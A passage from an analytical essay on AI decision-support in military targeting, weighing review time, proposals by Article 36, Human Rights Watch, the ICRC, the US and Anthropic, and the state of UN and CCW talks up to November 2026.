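A reader who judges by results will see a gap here, since civilians suffer the total harm. Schmitt's approach would leave it to states to close the gap. For Renic and Schwarz, a higher total is only part of the problem, because a force that carries out many more strikes also leaves its staff less time to think about each victim.

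### Who sets the tempo

Defenders of fast targeting argue that the enemy can leave no time for careful review. If the other side can find and hit an artillery battery within minutes, a crew that waits half an hour for a second opinion may be killed in the meantime. Armies are preparing for such fights. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, for example, British forces tried a prototype called ASGARD, which its promoters said could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

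The argument is sound for a launcher that is about to fire, but the attacker must still do some checking. Under Article 51, one side's violations do not free the other from its duty to take precautions, so an attacker may not skip review just because its enemy does.

Human Rights Watch replies that a force cannot create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. Koecke says much the same about a hypothetical gun that fires on a brain response. The point follows naturally from Article 57 of the Protocol, though no article states it in those words, because Article 57 binds the people who plan an attack and so choose its timetable.

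Still, a chosen tempo can have a real military purpose. Planners may want to hit 1,000 targets on the first day because surprise will prevent retaliation. The feasibility standard allows for such military considerations. It is better to ask what would have been lost by delaying the strike on each target.

Suppose 150 of the 1,000 targets are mobile launchers and 850 are fixed buildings that could wait. The team of 20 reviewers described earlier has 9.6 minutes per target if it must finish in one day. If it gives each launcher two minutes and spreads the buildings over five days, it can spend about 56 minutes on each building. A commander who insisted on finishing in one day would have to show what military advantage would be lost by taking four more, because the enemy's speed would explain a two-minute review of a launcher but not a 9.6-minute review of a school.

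### What the proposed rules would change

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the Protocol's article on weapons reviews, wants the most far-reaching change. In its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot call on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until new rules exist. They want these rules to prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, require states to disclose what their targeting systems do and any harm they cause, and let people refuse to have their personal data fed into the systems.

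Moyes and Guyot argue that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh the harm seen in real wars. That is a fair answer to suppliers who describe protective functions without giving results. But the record of recent wars does not separate the effect of AI from the effects of looser rules and heavier bombing, so it is stronger evidence for caution than for the claim that AI caused the harm. The right to refuse would also be hard to use, because a person in an enemy city has no practical way to withdraw their phone records from an intelligence agency.

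Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as "the basis for targeting decisions", and for transparency about how armies use AI. The moratorium would end once states met conditions that include reliable and lawfully gathered data, systems whose results investigators can trace, and human control at a speed and scale within "the cognitive capacities of users". The last condition would in effect limit how many recommendations a reviewer receives, and no current rule sets such a limit.

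Both proposals depend on the word "basis". If an object detector marks a lorry and an analyst then spends an hour confirming from other sources that it carries rockets, AI prompted the search but may not be the basis for the attack. Allowing that use might let an army claim to comply by adding a brief human check, but forbidding it would make analysts search satellite images by eye again, and they might miss signs of civilians as well as of weapons. A workable rule would probably have to specify what evidence the reviewer needs from sources other than the software.

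The ICRC is more permissive about decision support than about autonomous weapons. It accepts that the law contains no express ban on military AI, and its recommendations to the UN Secretary-General centre on preserving human control and judgement. It wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC has called for a ban on unpredictable ones and those that directly target people, and for restrictions on the rest. The ICRC's approach would let a targeting cell keep its software but might require more time, better information and a real power to refuse.

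The United States relies on existing law, its own policies and the responsibility of commanders. There is a reasonable case for this, since the Protocol and customary law already forbid attacking people without first trying to verify that they are lawful targets, and a new treaty would not bind states that did not join it. But commanders are held responsible mainly after a strike, and only if somebody investigates and publishes the findings. The Pentagon has lost most of its civilian-protection staff, so it now has fewer people to apply the law before a strike and to find out afterwards what went wrong.

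An AI supplier can also limit how its models are used. In February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic declined to let its language models be used for fully autonomous weapons.

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, argues that the refusal treats a person's approval as the main safeguard when it may not be one. She separates control, which includes the ability to intervene in time, from judgement, which means assessing the facts of a particular attack under the law. A reviewer may have control without exercising judgement. In her view, a program that only displays information leaves room for judgement, but one that turns data into a finished target profile strips away the context, so the person who approves the profile adds little. She concludes that decision-support systems can undermine judgement as badly as autonomous weapons do, and that armies use human approval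 to make these systems look legitimate.

Her criticism applies when a reviewer sees only a name, a score and a button. It is too broad to cover every tool that recommends targets, because a reviewer who can open the images and reports may recover the missing context. She also offers no direct evidence that armies adopted these systems to gain legitimacy, and saving labour would also explain their adoption. She does not call for a ban.

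Anthropic's refusal to allow one use does not imply that every other use is safe. The company's stated reason, that current models are not reliable enough, also matters for decision support. If a model marks a school as a target, a person reviewing its answer helps only if she can discover the mistake. The refusal did not cover uses such as ranking targets for human approval. It also applied to only one supplier, and the Pentagon turned to others.

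The proposals have different effects on three kinds of system:

| Proposal | Software recommends a target, a person approves | Software warns that civilians are present | Weapon selects and attacks by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Halted until new rules exist | Outside the halt | Separate prohibitions and duties |
| Human Rights Watch | Suspended until conditions are met | Probably outside the moratorium | Separate binding treaty |
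| ICRC | Allowed if people keep control and judgement | Allowed | Some banned, others restricted |
| United States | Allowed under existing law | Allowed | Allowed under existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Anthropic's refusal | Not affected | Not affected | Not with its models |

None of the five would set a maximum number of strikes or civilian deaths.

### The UN talks up to November 2026

States have discussed decision support and autonomous weapons in separate talks, and the talks on decision support have made less progress. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against.

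UN members discussed military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the options ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to sharing information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the participants agreed on little except that further talks would be useful. In *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says the talks could lead to a permanent forum but expects the great powers' reluctance to hinder this. In the General Assembly's autumn debate, the United States said that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

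A parallel series of summits on responsible military AI has also lost support. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of 80 states signed the non-binding recommendations of the 2026 meeting in Spain. The outcome of the 2024 summit in Seoul had been endorsed by 61 states. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on within the CCW for more than a decade. In September 2026, government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument but left its legal status open. In October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly for negotiations on rules and five voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

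The CCW's review conference in November was the chance to begin those negotiations. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations. When the conference closed early on 21 November, states had instead given the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a treaty was still possible, while the ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity.

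The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. Campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction in November, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report from WFTV. States that want a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. They might finish sooner, but the countries that voted no in October would probably not join.

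The November decision changes nothing for staff who review AI recommendations, because the experts' mandate covers only autonomous weapons and excludes systems that wait for a person's approval. If states eventually agree strict rules for autonomous weapons and none for decision support, an army could avoid the rules by adding an approval button. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the person pressing it had exercised any judgement, because, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, public information often does not establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. To close that loophole, the drafters would have to define human intervention by what the reviewer knew and had time to check.
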